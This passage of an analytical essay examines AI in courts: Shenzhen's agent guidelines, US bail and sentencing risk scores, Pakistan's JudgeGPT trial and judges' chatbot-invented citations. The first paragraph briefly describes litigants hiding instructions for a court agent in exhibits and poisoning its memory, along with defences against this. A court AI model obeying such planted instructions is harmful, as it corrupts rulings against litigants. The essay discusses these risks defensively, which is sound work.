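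The guidelines also address deceptive or false material in case documents, which was less of a danger for older court software. A litigant could hide an instruction to the agent in a scanned exhibit, or submit a statute invented by another AI system. If the agent has long-term memory, one poisoned document could affect later cases. The guidelines in principle forbid courts from feeding raw case documents directly to an agent, and require them to isolate its memory by case and clear it after each task.

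These are sensible precautions, and some are stricter than anything in the top court's 2022 Opinions. But with 2.7 hours for a whole case, a judge faced with a series of confirmation buttons may start pressing them without properly checking the agent's work. The guidelines don't require the judge to record her own view before seeing the agent's analysis, and they don't give the parties a right to know that a model drafted the reasons. They are also advice from a joint research group. *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, the English summary from the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), describes them as a reference and roadmap, and reports that the system has assisted in over 600,000 cases.

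National policy takes a similar position. In September 2025 Liu Guixiang, a judge of the top court, warned of bias, opacity and leaks of private data, according to Yoo (2025), *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, stressed AI's assistive role in his report to the national legislature and added that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This takes up one sentence of a long report, but the senior Party leadership is among those who review the text, as Zhu (2026) explains in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*.

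Elsewhere in the report, Zhang notes that a drunk driver who switches on driver assistance is still criminally liable. The rule for judges similarly establishes who is responsible for a mistake. It gives judges a reason to check the model's work but no extra time to do so.

The rollout will test how well these limits hold outside Shenzhen. AsiaNews reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces already use the programme, and that other cities may struggle to find staff with both legal and technical skills. The Blavatnik School of Government says AI training for people who work in China's criminal justice system is neither mandatory nor systematic. Courts that adopt the software will also find it easier to copy Shenzhen's caseload target than to check whether their judges still read the case files.

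## Risk scores for bail and sentencing in the United States

Judges in Shenzhen get several pages of reasoning from their court's software, while an American judge setting bail may get one sheet with three scores and a recommendation. The American tools are much cruder, but courts have used them for longer and have let researchers test them in randomised trials, so there is better evidence of how judges respond. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* cites the Bail Project's count of more than 60 US jurisdictions that use a risk tool before trial.

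### From nine facts to a recommendation

One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scientists built with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The software looks up the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history, such as past convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. Each fact is worth a number of points, which the designers estimated from past cases and rounded to whole numbers. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

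In an example with made-up weights, a 21-year-old might get two points for his age, one for an earlier conviction and one for a missed hearing. Those four points might give him a score of 3 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest. A local formula then turns his scores into a recommendation, such as release with regular check-ins.

The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning them into recommendations. A statistical estimate, such as a 20% chance of a new arrest for a group of defendants, doesn't determine whether that risk is too high to release someone. Local officials decide that when they write the formula, so a judge who follows the recommendation accepts their tolerance for risk as well as the prediction.

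Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and his co-author Ahmad Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found values between 0.57 and 0.75. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks about three in ten of these pairs incorrectly.

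In Utah, judges released some people without seeing the PSA. Among those the tool would also have recommended for release, 9.8% had a new arrest within two years, compared with 17.4% of those it would not have recommended. The tool identified a riskier group, but more than four in five people in that group had no new arrest. It also predicts arrests rather than crimes, so it may overstate the risk of people who live where police make more arrests.

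### State v. Loomis

Using a risk score at sentencing is more controversial than using one for bail, because a bail decision is mostly about what a defendant will do before trial, while a sentence also punishes what he has already done. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed risk scores at sentencing under certain conditions.

Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses the criminal file and an interview. He scored as high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. But the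 judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history as well as the score, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that he could check the answers on which the score was based, even though he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. It then set these conditions:

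- A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
- The score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The report must warn the judge about the tool's limits, including its secret formula, the lack of validation in Wisconsin and evidence that it may overstate the risk of minority offenders.

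The last warning partly reflects an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was much more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. The company behind COMPAS disputed this, but the two sides may have been using different definitions of fairness. One definition requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups, while another requires the tool to make the same proportion of errors in each. No realistic tool can meet both requirements if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

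The first condition is also hard to reconcile with diverting low-risk offenders from prison, which the court allows. If two people would otherwise go to prison and a low score keeps one out, the other's high score has helped put him in prison.

The conditions are even harder to enforce. The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". He may have been right, but a judge who had been anchored by the score could sincerely say the same. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A judge's explanation of one sentence can't show whether the judge considered the score or relied on it. To find out, researchers need to compare many similar cases, some where judges saw the score and some where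 they didn't.

### The Wisconsin trial

Researchers made that comparison for bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial assigned cases over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Judges saw the PSA in some cases but not others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the allocation was essentially random because a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Judges chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases a defendant without a deposit, and they could ignore the recommendation.

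*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across 1,891 first arrests, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and showing judges the PSA added only about 5.6 percentage points. These results differ from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's statement that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time.

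It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody can see what the defendant would have done with a signature bond. Random allocation avoids this problem, because both groups of cases should contain about the same proportion of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA release two more such people per hundred cases, they must have demanded cash from two fewer. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors.

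Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in judges' errors when they saw the PSA, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no clear sign that seeing the PSA made judges better at overriding it when it was wrong. Following it in every case would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. Recommendations from Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, were also harsher than the judges' decisions.

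The researchers then looked for the best rule for when to show judges the PSA. The best rule limited the PSA to defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and it would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point.

These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings. The results are still good evidence that the PSA had little influence on these judges, though weaker evidence that the judges used it well.

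### Utah and the meaning of an override

Imai and colleagues ran a second trial, partly funded by Arnold Ventures, in four Utah counties and analysed 9,855 first arrests. Judges made decisions at this stage without a hearing. A judge read the charges and a police officer's short sworn account of the arrest, could search for a criminal record online, and entered a decision in a computer system. The file also included the PSA for a random selection of defendants.

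The table compares the two trials, with percentages calculated from the shares in both papers. "Release" means the judge did not require cash bail, though a defendant might have stayed in jail for another reason.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: decisions that match the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Dane County: release when the PSA recommends it | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County: release against the recommendation | 57% | 48% |
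| Utah: decisions that match the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Utah: release when the PSA recommends it | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: release against the recommendation | 15% | 16% |

The PSA recommended release for about two thirds of defendants in both places. That was stricter than judges in Dane County, who released 75% of defendants when they didn't see it, and much more lenient than judges in Utah, who released only 18%. Utah's judges overrode the PSA more than twice as often, but this doesn't show that they examined cases more carefully, since they may just have been used to setting cash bail. In both places, seeing the PSA made judges' decisions match its recommendation in about six more cases in every hundred.

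Seeing the PSA led Utah's judges to release more of the people it recommended for release, but hardly changed how they treated the others. This might be because a judge who releases someone can shift blame to the tool only if it recommended the release.

There are other explanations. Judges may have learned something useful from a low score about a defendant they knew only from a police officer's account. They were also refusing to release 85% of the people whom the tool did not recommend for release, so they had less room to become stricter. To isolate the effect of blame, a study could compare defendants with the same score. Judges would see a recommendation for some defendants and only the score for others. If judges released more people when they had the recommendation, the extra releases could not be due to better information about risk.

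### Overrides in Virginia and elsewhere

Neither trial shows what happens after judges have used a tool for many years. Virginia introduced one for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence fell over time. If judges had become complacent, its influence would probably have grown.

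The decline may have happened because judges learned where the tool went wrong, or because they went back to their old habits once it was no longer new. Only the first explanation would suggest that they were checking its advice carefully.

Stevenson and Doleac also found that a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted overrides towards leniency, while overrides for black defendants tended to make sentences longer. Overrides can therefore bring back a bias that the tool might have limited. In a simulation, the researchers estimated that judges who always followed the advice to divert offenders would have sent fewer people to prison and given shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending. But they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned some of them because of real dangers that the score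 missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

Whether an override helps depends on the judge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared 62 judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025) and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm would have. These judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

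Both groups used information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only one group picked out information that mattered. If a court told all its judges to override less, that group's decisions would get worse and the other group's would improve. The court would do better to show each judge how her past overrides turned out, although it could do this only for the defendants she released. The sample is small, so the traits that separate good judges from bad ones may differ elsewhere.

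### The case for following an algorithm more

The best evidence that judges should rely more on an algorithm comes from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a more complex model than the PSA on past bail cases and compared its predictions with the judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with those at highest risk.

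The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Random assignment makes the two judges' defendants similar, and the outcomes for the lenient judge's 90 are known. If the algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of those 90 to jail, 80 remain free, and researchers can compare their outcomes with those of the 80 the strict judge released.

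The simulation suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that inconsistency causes many of their errors. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, for example by releasing a high-risk person because the charge was minor.

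These are large gains, but they depend on several assumptions. The simulation assumes that judges should consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. The law in that court required this, but judges may have had other concerns, such as whether a defendant would lose his job. The results held up when the researchers allowed for some of these concerns. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released, under different assumptions. The figures also assume that the algorithm's choices would take effect, and judges who could override them might undo much of the gain.

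In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan used the same data to estimate that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. He found that an algorithm improved results if it replaced judges only where they made such mistakes. The benefit of replacing them in every case was less certain and depended on how one weighed unnecessary detention against crime.

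In the Wisconsin trial, by contrast, following the PSA in every case would have increased errors. This is compatible with Kleinberg's finding because the two studies concern different algorithms and different judges. A court therefore can't conclude from Kleinberg's study that its judges should defer to the tool it has. It would first need to test that tool against those judges.

### Would judges treat a written draft the same way?

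Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite a review of 22 observational studies that linked risk tools to modest reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They also want more research that follows judges over time. Their conclusion is reasonable for the tools studied so far, which are mostly simple and nearly all American.

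It is less clear that judges would treat a fluent draft judgment the same way. A judge who sees a score of 4 out of 6 usually knows things about the case that the score leaves out. She may have heard the defendant explain a missed hearing, which gives her a reason to depart from the recommendation. A language model's draft can discuss that explanation if it is in the file, so she may assume that the draft accounts for everything relevant.

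Rejecting a draft judgment also takes more work than ignoring a risk score. A judge in Dane County could ignore the PSA and set whatever bail she wanted, but a judge who rejects a draft may have to write another judgment herself, which used to take about an hour in Shenzhen.

An AI-drafted ruling gives a judge more to check than a risk score does. A score of 4 contains no argument to test, but a draft might contain errors she can check for, such as citing a law that doesn't exist or misstating what a witness said. Judges who are used to overriding scores may be just as willing to override a draft. But a judge has to go back to the testimony to catch a misquoted witness, and a well-written draft may make that seem unnecessary.

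## Pakistan: a randomised trial of an AI assistant for judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that can research the law and draft a judgment, whereas the Wisconsin and Utah trials tested a sheet of scores. They built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, from 118 district courts. They call their study the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system.

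Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts, where judges hear witnesses and establish the facts. Judges in the study decided an average of about 115 cases a month, nearly twice the rate in Shenzhen, and had little help with research or drafting. Only about a quarter were familiar with large language models before the study.

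### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of 128,292 Pakistani court rulings and 943 statutes. One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person to file a family suit. To answer such a question, the software chooses search terms, searches the library for passages that contain them and adds the ten best matches to the question. The language model then writes an answer, with footnotes that open the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given.

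This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent a ruling and makes its citations easier to check. The answer can still be wrong, because the search ranks passages by matching words and can miss a ruling that makes the same point in different words. The model can also misread a real ruling.

### Who got the tool, and when

| Judges | Start | JudgeGPT | Training |
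|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | March 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 492 | September 2024 | Yes | Targeted |
| 218 | February 2025 | Yes | Targeted |
| 180 | February 2025 | Yes | Generic |
| 182 | February 2025 | No | Generic |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered technology and law, including the limits and biases of AI, but didn't teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Because the control group took the generic course too, researchers could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of attending a course.

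According to the trial's October 2024 analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024 and were randomly assigned to start at once or wait until September. Both groups received targeted training. All the judges with generic training started in 2025, so the trial was not a single random draw into three groups. Comparing everyone who had targeted training with everyone else therefore partly compares early volunteers with later ones. Mehmood and colleagues report that judges in the different waves had similar characteristics before they started, which makes this less worrying but doesn't remove the difference in timing.

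### Training raised use, but use later fell

Targeted training increased judges' use of the AI assistant about fourfold. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. The gap kept widening over those weeks, so the effect of the training lasted beyond any initial curiosity.

Use later fell from that level, according to monthly figures in Mehmood and colleagues' appendix on costs. In March 2024, 75% of registered users logged in, and they sent an average of 76 prompts each. The number of active users peaked at 692 a year later, after more judges had joined. By May 2026, the number had fallen to 234, or 15% of registered users, and they sent an average of only 14 prompts each. The figures include a few test accounts and court secretaries, but far too few to explain the decline.

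The platform's records can't show whether judges stopped using AI or moved to newer chatbots. In a survey about three months after the course, 55% of the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. Many judges were evidently using other chatbots on their own.

Targeted training raised this self-reported frequent use by 13 percentage points. The increase came mainly from the judges who started in March 2024. Among those who started in February 2025, frequent use was 7.7 points higher in the targeted-training group than in the control group, and 6.8 points higher in the generic-training group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these groups are small, so a real benefit from training could have gone undetected.

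The survey also lost many participants, with usable answers from 73% of judges with targeted training, 53% of those with generic training and 58% of the control group. If judges who liked AI were more willing to reply, the results would exaggerate its popularity. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that targeted training raised frequent use by between 2 and 32 points, so the effect is probably positive but its size is very uncertain.

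### What judges asked for

The researchers used a language model to sort the judges' requests by task. The table shows the average share for each task across 805 judges.

| Request | Average share |
|---|---|
| Answer a general legal question | 40% |
| Improve text the judge supplied | 17% |
| Write new text | 15% |
| Find statutes or rulings | 12% |
| Suggest a ruling in a particular case | 8% |
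| Summarise a document or answer questions about it | 4% |
| Translation, critique, personal and other uses | 5% |

Compared with generic training, targeted training moved judges away from general legal questions and towards editing and summarising. The course had taught them that open questions carry a high risk of hallucination, where a model presents invented information as fact. Answers to open questions are also harder to check. A judge who asks the model to correct the grammar of her order knows what the order should say and can compare the two versions. If she asks for the time limit on an unfamiliar type of claim, she has to research the law herself to check the answer.

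This is good evidence that a short course can change how judges rely on AI as well as how much. But a judge who sends a safer mix of requests can still send more risky ones in total. For example, an untrained judge who sends 50 prompts, half of them open legal questions, asks 25 risky questions. A trained judge who sends 200 prompts, 30% of them open legal questions, asks 60.

Summarising also carries more risk than the word suggests. The researchers' category includes extracting facts, finding contradictions in testimony and evaluating evidence in a document. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, based on discussions with 12 British judges, reports that participants considered finding the facts a central task of trial judges and would not hand it to AI. A summary of a deposition can omit the sentence that shows a witness is lying, and a judge who reads only the summary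 won't know that it is missing.

The researchers also classified requests by how much of the decision the judge handed over. On average, 18% of a judge's requests involved "substantive delegation", in which the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked how the case should end. If the same share applied to all 135,000 conversations on the platform, about 24,000 would have involved substantive delegation.

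Targeted training led judges to give the model more tasks in which they had already made the decision. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most requests, but nearly a fifth concerned who should win or why, which is a substantial minority for requests of that kind. The classification was based only on the judges' prompts, so it can't show whether judges followed the answers.

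### Did JudgeGPT help courts resolve more cases?

Court records gave totals for districts, not individual judges. So the researchers calculated each district's exposure by dividing the number of its judges who got JudgeGPT in March 2024 by the number working there in 2023. They compared how the number of resolved cases changed in districts with more and less exposure.

They estimate that a district with the median exposure of 20% resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none. This is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases. Judges didn't report working longer on research or administration, so the extra cases don't seem to come from longer hours.

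The effect looks more surprising per judge. If one judge in five raised the whole district's output by 6.3%, each of those judges must have become about a third more productive. The paper's own calculation is 462 extra cases per judge each year. But judges with targeted training had sent only a little over 200 prompts each after 40 weeks, which would mean about two extra resolved cases per prompt. Judges could have reused one good template in dozens of similar orders, and the course itself may have made them more efficient, but the effect is still very large for such light use of the tool.

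The way the researchers measured exposure may explain part of it. They randomly chose which volunteers got JudgeGPT first, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district wasn't random. A district with many volunteers would tend to have high exposure, and its courts might have been improving anyway because their judges were keen on reform. The researchers found no significant differences between districts with high and low exposure before the trial. A better comparison would also have held the share of volunteers constant, so that the remaining differences in exposure came only from the random draw.

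National swings in the number of cases closed make a 6.3% effect harder to isolate. Pakistan's trial courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024, after the number halved between 2021 and 2022. The analysis removes the average change in each year, but some districts may have contributed more to the 2024 increase for reasons unrelated to AI. The results cover only one year after the rollout, so researchers can't yet tell whether the difference lasted.

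The estimate may also be less precise than it appears. A district's exposure cannot exceed 1, which means every judge had the tool, but the paper's summary table lists an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The text gives 0.20 as the standard deviation, while the table lists it as the median. This may be only a mistake in the table. But if the regression used the table's values, a few extreme districts could have driven the result and made it look far more certain than it was.

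Other checks are more reassuring. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and when they used the logarithm of the number of judges with JudgeGPT instead of their share. The logarithm version was much less precise, and with all the controls its result was significant only at the 10% level. The main estimate might also be too low, because the researchers counted the 492 judges who got JudgeGPT in September 2024 as unexposed, although they had it for the last months of the year.

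The trial offers some evidence that JudgeGPT and targeted training helped courts resolve more cases, but the size of the gain is doubtful. The trial can't show that the gain depended on targeted training, because no judge had JudgeGPT with only generic training until February 2025, and the court records stop at the end of 2024.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* put a return of $38.50 per dollar in its headline. This figure comes from a hypothetical court in which 8 judges with JudgeGPT replace 10 without it. The calculation leaves out the labour costs of developing and maintaining the tool and relies on the one-third gain in productivity. Mehmood and colleagues say they did not observe any reduction in the number of judges or in budgets.

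### Appeals and written judgments

The researchers found no sign in appeals within the district courts that faster decisions meant more wrong ones. At median exposure, appeals fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19. The decline was not significant under the strictest statistical corrections, so the safest reading is that appeals barely changed.

Fewer than 2% of resolved cases led to such an appeal. As in Shenzhen, a low appeal rate is weak evidence that the verdicts were correct. Researchers don't yet know how often higher courts reversed the verdicts, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

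The researchers also examined judgments that judges had submitted during the course. A detection tool classified 15% of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-generated, and the estimate for judges with targeted training was 8.5 percentage points higher. This suggests that some of JudgeGPT's language reached final judgments, but the evidence is weak. Only 191 judges provided the necessary texts, and among them, a judge's assigned group only weakly predicted whether the judge used JudgeGPT. A statistical test that remains valid in that situation did not rule out zero effect.

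To measure quality, the researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each judge's earlier and later judgments without being told which was which. It rated the later one better in 42% of comparisons in the control group and about 59% in the group given targeted training, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Two Pakistani lawyers who reviewed a sample agreed with the model's ratings 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

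The model and the lawyers compared pairs of written judgments on matters such as clarity, facts and reasoning. A judgment can score well on all of these and still describe the evidence wrongly, which a reader could discover only from the case file. The comparison is therefore much better evidence of whether AI made judgments worse to read than of whether the right party won.

The data don't support the warning in the paper's ethics appendix that access to AI without targeted training may reduce the quality of judgments, though the concern is reasonable. The estimate for judges with generic training is positive but too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. The benefits of targeted training are clearest in how judges used the tool.

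### Whether judges caught its mistakes

When they first registered the trial, Ash and Mehmood described the system as "protected against plagiarism, hallucination, and providing false citations", especially when combined with training. The 2026 paper is more cautious and says judges must verify the answers, but it gives no error rate for JudgeGPT, so readers can't tell how many mistakes there were to catch.

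In a 2025 ruling, Pakistan's Supreme Court endorsed AI as a way to make courts more efficient but required it to support judges, not replace them, according to IPRI (2025), a policy brief on the case. Nukta, a news site, reports that the court warned of automation bias and told judges to take a "trust-but-verify" approach. The court cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal outputs. JudgeGPT uses the same family of models, though its library should make it more reliable on Pakistani law.

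The trial did not test whether judges followed that advice. The researchers built the tool, and Ash taught the courses in every group. They declare no financial conflict of interest, and they published usage and cost figures that make some of their claims easier to question. An independent team should still repeat the study, preferably with outcomes that don't depend on the developers' measures.

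Researchers could test verification fairly simply by giving judges from all three groups the same fictional case file and an answer from JudgeGPT that cites a real ruling for a point that isn't in it. They would then count how many judges opened the footnote, noticed the mistake and corrected the order. The test could be a course assignment, so that no litigant would be affected if a judge missed the mistake.

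## Judges who used chatbots on their own initiative

The judges in the Pakistani trial got a tool built for them that drew on a library of real rulings. Elsewhere, judges and their staff have used ChatGPT or similar chatbots on their own initiative, often before their court had any policy on them.

The best count so far covers US federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in December 2025. Only 112 (22.3%) replied. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

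Those figures overstate how many judges use chatbots, because half the tools on the list are products for lawyers. The most popular tool, used by 38.4% of the judges, was the AI research feature of the legal database Westlaw. ChatGPT came second with 28.6%, but only five judges used it weekly and none daily. Fifteen judges who reported using a tool said later in the survey that they don't use AI in their work. If the later answer is correct, the share of users is closer to half.

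The low response rate is a bigger problem. The 61.6% represents 69 judges. If none of the 390 who didn't reply used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to guess whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, while those who use chatbots quietly may have preferred not to.

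| Task | Share of judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, articles and other papers outside a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges. The survey didn't ask what they decided this way, so they may have meant anything from a hearing date to who should win the case.

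Good surveys from other countries are scarce. In Pakistan, 55% of the judges in the trial's control group said they used generative AI at work at least once or twice a week, more than twice the American rate. But they had volunteered for a course on technology and law, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, uses AI himself. Wu describes his routine in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. He uploads the court filings and gets a chronology that a law clerk might need an hour to write. He may also ask for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. After deciding a case in an area of law he knows well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling.

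Rodriguez also said that if he were asked to end an age discrimination case without a trial, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to find statements that appear discriminatory. He calls AI "an extra set of eyes", which is fair as long as he also reads the witness statements.

Judges can also end up relying on chatbots through their staff's work. In the survey, 39.8% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some admitted they didn't know what their staff did. A third permitted staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and 24% had no official policy. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. The AI version cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

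### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

In October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley questioned two federal judges about orders he called "error-ridden" (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025). Each judge replied by letter that a staff member had used a chatbot.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case. The intern told nobody and broke the rules of both the chambers and the law school. Neals's chambers normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, but an early draft of the opinion went onto the public docket on 30 June without any of them. Defence lawyers pointed out mistakes in it on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

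The other order came from Mississippi, in a lawsuit over the state's teaching policies. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to summarise public documents in the case. Again, an early draft went onto the docket without the usual review. It was a temporary restraining order, which binds the parties at once. The defendants asked the court to clarify it, and the court replaced it with a corrected order three days after issuing the original.

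According to Wu, the errors in the two orders included citations to cases that don't exist, invented quotes and false descriptions of what a plaintiff had alleged. Staff could have found them by checking a legal database or the complaint. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, attributes the episodes to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and that may well describe the intern and the clerk. The judges' own failure was different because, on their account, the drafts went out before the reviewers saw them. Neither judge explains how an unfinished draft came to be filed in his name or says whether he had read it.

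The two judges chose different remedies. Neals already had a verbal ban on using generative AI for research and drafting, and he put it in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before he sees it, with printouts of all the cited cases attached. The printouts should expose an invented case, but the second clerk would also have to read the plaintiffs' complaint to notice that a draft had misdescribed it.

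In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), some judges and law professors say courts have more to gain by embracing the technology than by banning it. The New Jersey case gives them some support, since an intern under a ban has a reason to hide using a chatbot, and a reviewer who doesn't know about it may not look for invented cases. But allowing chatbots wouldn't by itself have caught the errors. Both chambers already had a citation check that would probably have found the fake cases if anyone had run it.

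A ban is also hard to define because, as Neals notes, ordinary research products now have AI built in, including the software his clerks use to check citations. Judges in the survey tended to trust such products more than chatbots. A 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites found that legal research tools from two leading companies were more reliable than general chatbots but still made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. The companies say the tools have improved since.

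Federal judges got their first shared guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi order. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, such as deciding cases. It also recommends that users independently verify everything a tool produces and consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

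### Four invented precedents in India

In the Indian case, the judge used the tool personally, so there was no supervisor to catch the error. In a dispute over a property injunction, the trial court had sent a lawyer to record the property's physical features, and the defendants objected to the lawyer's report. In August 2025 the judge dismissed their objections, citing four earlier decisions. The defendants looked for these decisions and told the High Court that none of them existed.

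When the High Court asked for an explanation, the judge acknowledged that they had used an AI tool for the first time in drafting the order, according to the legal site ApniLaw. The judge also conceded that the rulings did not appear in official sources. The High Court realised that AI had generated them and added a word of caution. It then considered the objections on their merits and upheld the order.

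The defendants appealed again, and two judges of the Supreme Court of India took a much sterner view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Another Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Another* (2026), an order of 27 February. They said that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They stopped the trial court from relying on the lawyer's report for the time being and asked the country's senior law officers and the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to respond.

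The High Court's approach has some merit. If the objections were bad anyway, the fake citations didn't change the result, and a fresh hearing would take more of both sides' time and money. Appeal courts routinely uphold right results that lower courts reached for the wrong reasons. But a litigant can't argue against a precedent that nobody can read. And if citing an invented ruling has no consequences whenever the result is defensible, a busy judge has little reason to check citations.

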